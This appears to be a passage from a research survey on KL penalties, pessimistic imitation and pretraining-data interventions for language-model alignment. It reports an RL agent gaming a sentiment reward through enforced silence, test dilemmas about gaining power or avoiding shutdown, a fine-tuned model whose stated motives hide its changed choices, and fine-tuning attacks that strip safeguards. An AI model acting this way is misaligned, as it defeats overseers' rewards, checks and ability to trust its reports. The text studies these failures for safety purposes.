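Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model by setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent was trained to maximize the total score before the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the agent's reference model.

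The researchers could not find a constant KL penalty that worked. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning. They instead built a network whose divergence from Mixtral over a whole transcript could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats.

An empty student reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing as well. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the transcript. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns. After several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. When allowed 10 nats, the agent couldn't force silence, but it used nearly all of them trying and had moderate success.

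GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged pairs of transcripts. It chose Mixtral's own teacher over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3%.

With the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

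A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference model produces it once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations, so they infer that silence is more likely under Mixtral than in its training data. They did not measure how often the training text contains such exchanges. Even if the reference model were a perfect imitator, rewarding silence would produce some of this behaviour if any real teacher were ever silent.

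They acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test the theorem. Solomonoff induction is not a realistic learning algorithm, and Mixtral and the training method were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the results don't support their claim that high-reward policies tend to be simple. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent earned too little reward.

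### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator's average over hypotheses with a minimum. Their pessimistic imitator ranks hypotheses about the demonstrators by posterior weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Each action then gets the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

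Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The pessimistic imitator keeps the first two. The first assigns 0.9 to action A and 0.1 to action B, and the second assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to action C. The imitator takes A 70% of the time, asks for help 30% of the time, and never takes B or C. An ordinary Bayesian average would take B at least 6% of the time and C at least 9%.

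If the imitator keeps the correct hypothesis about the demonstrators in its set, it never gives an action more probability than they do. A policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it does from the demonstrators, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the demonstrators. The correct hypothesis stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times that hypothesis's prior weight.

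That condition is hard to meet because a full description of human behaviour would have a tiny prior weight. α would have to be tiny too, so the imitator would keep a vast number of hypotheses that could disagree. Requests for help become rarer, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time. But the probability could still fall as slowly as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

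The exact method is intractable, and nobody knows how to build even a good approximation. Today's language models learn by maximising predictive accuracy, which does not encourage pessimism. Several networks could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

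### Prior weight or temperature?

Developers can already change an ordinary prior by changing its training text. In the odds form, this changes a harmful mode's starting odds, while β affects only how much the reward gap counts. The table compares cutting the harmful mode's starting weight to a tenth with lowering β. In both cases, the only other mode is an honest one, and all responses within a mode earn the same reward.

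| Setting | Harmful mode earns 1 less | Both earn the same | Harmful mode earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight 1%, β = 0.25 | 0.018% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Starting weight 1%, β = 0.1 | 0.00005% | 1% | 2.7% |
| Starting weight 0.1%, β = 0.25 | 0.0018% | 0.1% | 0.15% |

Cutting the starting weight of harmful responses lowers their odds about tenfold in every column. Lowering β helps only when the reward is lower for harmful responses, but its effect is then much larger. Tempering the reference model can also suppress a rare mode when rewards are equal, but it suppresses rare good responses too.

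A better prior does not make a small β safe. If the harmful mode's reward is 0.1 higher, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.03 raises that mode's odds about tenfold, which cancels the benefit of the cleaner data.

To change the prior, someone has to recognise the relevant text, which may be easier than recognising a deceptive response. The reader of a story about a deceptive AI usually learns about the deception, whereas a deceptive assistant tries to hide it.

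### Changing descriptions of AI

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early case for using preferences during pretraining. They tested five objectives, and conditional training, which uses labelled text, was the best overall. It reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten and satisfied preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. According to Korbak's thesis, however, filtering did better than conditional training on a programming test, and another objective, unlikelihood training, was more robust to attempts to provoke toxic text.

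A more recent experiment changed only what the training text said about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first used ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, which discarded about 9% of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they added machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, making up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's added documents and badly in the other's.

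The researchers tested the models on 4,174 two-option dilemmas in which one option was misaligned but useful for ends such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered situations from 2,671 of the dilemmas but not the other 1,503. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often each chose the misaligned option. For the last column, the researchers prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

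| Pretraining text | Base model, covered dilemmas | Base model, other dilemmas | After post-training, covered dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to dilemmas that the documents did not cover. Compared with ordinary text, the good examples lowered the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight in the base model, but only about five after post-training. If post-training had applied the same reward tilt to both models, that factor would have stayed roughly constant.

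A simple change in prior weight doesn't explain the results for the model whose pretraining text included badly behaved AI. It was the worst of the four models before post-training, but better afterwards than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added similar documents only near the end of pretraining, the models were still worse than the ordinary one after post-training, making misaligned choices 42–43% of the time.

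Good examples, by contrast, worked well even when added late. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of training gave a rate of 9% after post-training, the same as adding ten times as many throughout training. Developers could therefore improve an existing base model without retraining it from scratch.

The effect may be narrower than it appears from the figures. Fiction featuring kind AI companions worked much less well than documents about situations like those in the test. Each model was trained only once, and the models only had to choose between two written options, which is far easier than behaving well during a long task. The post-training included no reinforcement learning. The models trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven ability tests.

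### How long does a better prior last?

Tice and colleagues continued training their models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming examples, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same. But the better prior did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment. All four models gave broadly misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations.

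Inoculation prompting reduces emergent misalignment by giving bad behaviour an innocent explanation during fine-tuning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to supply the explanation in advance by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. This did not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

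In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created a case in which fine-tuning couldn't distinguish two motives. A model chose crews for ships in a fictional trading world, and its motive could be either to follow a charter of rules or to pick the cheapest crew. They trained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which both motives led to the same choice.

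In later decisions where the two motives favoured different choices, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents maximised profit 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples fitted both motives equally well, so the difference came from the prior, as the odds form predicts.

When the researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with decisions that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. Bayes' rule can explain this too. If each conflicting example carried 1 nat of evidence against the charter motive, the odds would shift by a factor of e¹⁶⁴, enough to overwhelm almost any prior. In conversation, the changed model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the problem.

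The documents also had limited influence on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. They raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. Their effect also depended on the training method. In another Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. Both motives earned the same reward, so an ideal tilt would have preserved the difference in the prior.

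### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model needs specific facts to help with some kinds of harm, so filtering pretraining data can remove the ability as well as make the model less likely to use it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology text as a stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version ran those documents through a classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless.

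Researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. Strict filtering of the training data lowered accuracy from 43% to 35%. When the models scored each answer separately, without seeing the list of options, filtering lowered accuracy from 36% to 24%, about chance. The average score for general knowledge barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%, and filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

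The filtered models' lost knowledge was hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology text. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly disabled a leading post-training safeguard. The models had no instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how well the effect holds in a complete assistant.

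Filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding the post-training safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

Later methods make relearning even harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a test case. For the largest models, filtering slowed learning in the removed field as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also trained a model during pretraining to predict medical text badly. To restore normal performance at one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

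### When harmful text helps

Removing harmful text can also remove what a model needs to recognise harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

| Share of 4chan text | No post-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation |
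|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

Training on 4chan text made the base model more toxic but the post-trained models less toxic. With weak activation steering, the toxicity score was 16.3 for the model trained on 10% 4chan text and 36.3 for the one trained on clean text. With strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 4chan text and 46% of the time against the model trained on clean text.

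Giving toxic text more weight in the prior could not by itself produce this reversal under an ideal tilt with the same reward. Li and colleagues found that more toxic text helped the network represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so post-training could reduce toxicity with less damage to everything else. This benefit comes from the network's limitations, which the tilt formula leaves out.

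O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on text with toxic and harmful content filtered out. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks and substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing harmful examples. The successful documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment fit this account, because they often described an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

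Filtering out a field doesn't always prevent a model from learning how to behave in it. Rathi and Radford found that they could still align their models on medical topics after filtering out medical text. But discarding text can have other drawbacks. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) found that large, well-trained models benefit even from text that developers normally reject as low quality, although it did not study harmful text specifically.

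More harmful text is not always better, either. In the artificial world of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, more examples of the unwanted behaviour in pretraining made it spread further after training on a hard task. In Li and colleagues' experiment, toxicity after direct preference optimisation was lowest when 15% of the pretraining text came from 4chan, and rose again at 20%. They recommend finding the best proportion by experiment, since it probably depends on the model and the data.
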